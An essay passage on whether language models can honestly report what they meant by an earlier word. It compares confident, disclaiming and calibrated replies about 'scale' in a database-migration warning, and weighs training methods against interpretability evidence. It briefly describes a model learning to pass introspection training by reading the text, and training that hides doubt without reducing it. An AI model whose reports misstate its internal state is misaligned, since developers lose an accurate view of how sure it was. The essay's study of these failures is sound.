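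Li's other difficulty is that many examples are too easy. In "Paris is the capital of", anyone can guess that "Paris" matters more to the model's next word than "the" does, so a correct answer doesn't require introspection. A conversation that mentioned only subscribers would be just as uninformative. If most training examples were like that, the model could score well by explaining the text instead of introspecting.

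The final test should use other words, such as "access" or "performance", and meanings that nobody planted, because the model might learn only to report the effects of hidden instructions about "scale". A model that passed would probably still have trouble with readings that form in late layers. But this training would reward a report about past wording for matching the state behind that wording, unlike training on hedges or on users' requests.

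### Changing the wording and leaving the doubt

More simply, a company could penalise vague words, but the model might stop writing them without becoming any clearer about the facts. In one of Anthropic's experiments, researchers told a model not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while it copied an unrelated sentence. It copied the sentence perfectly, but the lens still showed "bridge". Across 40 different concepts, the forbidden one appeared among the lens's top five words at some point in nearly every trial. The experiment used an instruction rather than a penalty during training, but it shows that a model's writing can reveal little about its internal state.

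Liang's shopping assistants are a closer warning. After their training, customers saw more confident answers from models that knew no more than before.

A penalty on "could" might have the same effect. Suppose a model hedges half of its warnings before training and a fifth of them afterwards, but its answers to the same repeated question conflict just as often. The training has then made the model express doubt less often without reducing the doubt. If the developer asked the model whether it had been sure of a warning, the transcript would contain only the unhedged statement, and the model might well answer yes.

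Rewarding candour carries the opposite risk. If human judges prefer replies that sound modest, a model can learn to add "I may have been unclear" to its explanations without making them more accurate. To check whether either kind of training has worked, a company has to compare the model's explanations with other evidence, such as whether fresh answers agree with each other or a meaning that researchers planted.

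### Three replies about "scale"

A company also has to decide what a good answer looks like. Suppose the developer has mentioned both the 40,000 subscribers and the twenty years of records, and asks what the model meant by "scale". It could reply with a confident memory:

"I meant the number of users. I was thinking of peak traffic on Monday mornings."

This is short and easy to act on, and it may be true. But the developer can't check it, and it hides the possibility that a slow copy is the greater danger.

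Or it could give a blanket disclaimer:

"I'm a language model, so I had no intentions and can't know what I meant."

This reply claims too much, although it sounds more careful. Philosophers disagree about whether models have intentions, and in some experiments a model's reports did depend on its earlier states. The reply also gives the developer no information about this word, since the model could give the same reply about any word it has written.

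A more useful reply would separate what the text supports from what the model can't confirm:

"The most likely reading is the number of users, since you have 40,000 subscribers, but the wording could also refer to the twenty years of records. I can't confirm that I had either in mind. Before you set a date, I'd time a trial copy of one year's records, then run a traffic test."

The developer can check the first sentence against the conversation and follow the recommendation without knowing what the model meant earlier. The reply makes only one, modest claim about the model's past. If the trial copy takes nine hours, the developer will learn more about the migration from that result than they could have from any memory of what the model meant.

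The model needs to give this much detail only when the possible readings would lead to different actions. This reply has more than three times as many words as the confident one, and few people want a paragraph every time they ask about a word. Askell and Carlsmith also warn against help that hedges everything. If the developer had asked what "it" referred to in a sentence with one possible answer, the model could just give that answer. Even in this case, it could shorten the reply to: "Probably users, going by your subscriber numbers, but I can't confirm that. I'd also time a trial copy."

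Another worry is that a developer who learns that the model can't confirm what it meant may well start to doubt the rest of its advice, or prefer a rival chatbot that always seems to remember. This gives companies a commercial reason to favour the confident reply. But the advice about the migration was based on the records, the traffic and what usually goes wrong when people move databases, not on the model's memory. The evidence never supported confidence in that memory, so a developer can lose that confidence and still have the same reasons to trust the advice.

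The most serious objection to the modest reply is that it may be too modest. If the model's state did represent the number of users, and its answer depends on that state, "I can't confirm" understates the support for its answer. The constitution's rule about confidence forbids underconfidence as well as overconfidence. If a model learned to say "I can't confirm" automatically, the reply would just be a more polite disclaimer.

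However, "I can't confirm" is weaker than "I don't know". A model may give the right answer because of its earlier state and still be unable to tell this apart from a good guess. If the model's reasoning from before the warning is still available and mentions a slow copy, the model should say so and drop the disclaimer. If tests showed that it identified its own meanings clearly better than an outsider could, "I probably meant the number of users" would be a fair report. Without such evidence, the model helps the developer more by explaining how it reads the sentence and what it would check first.
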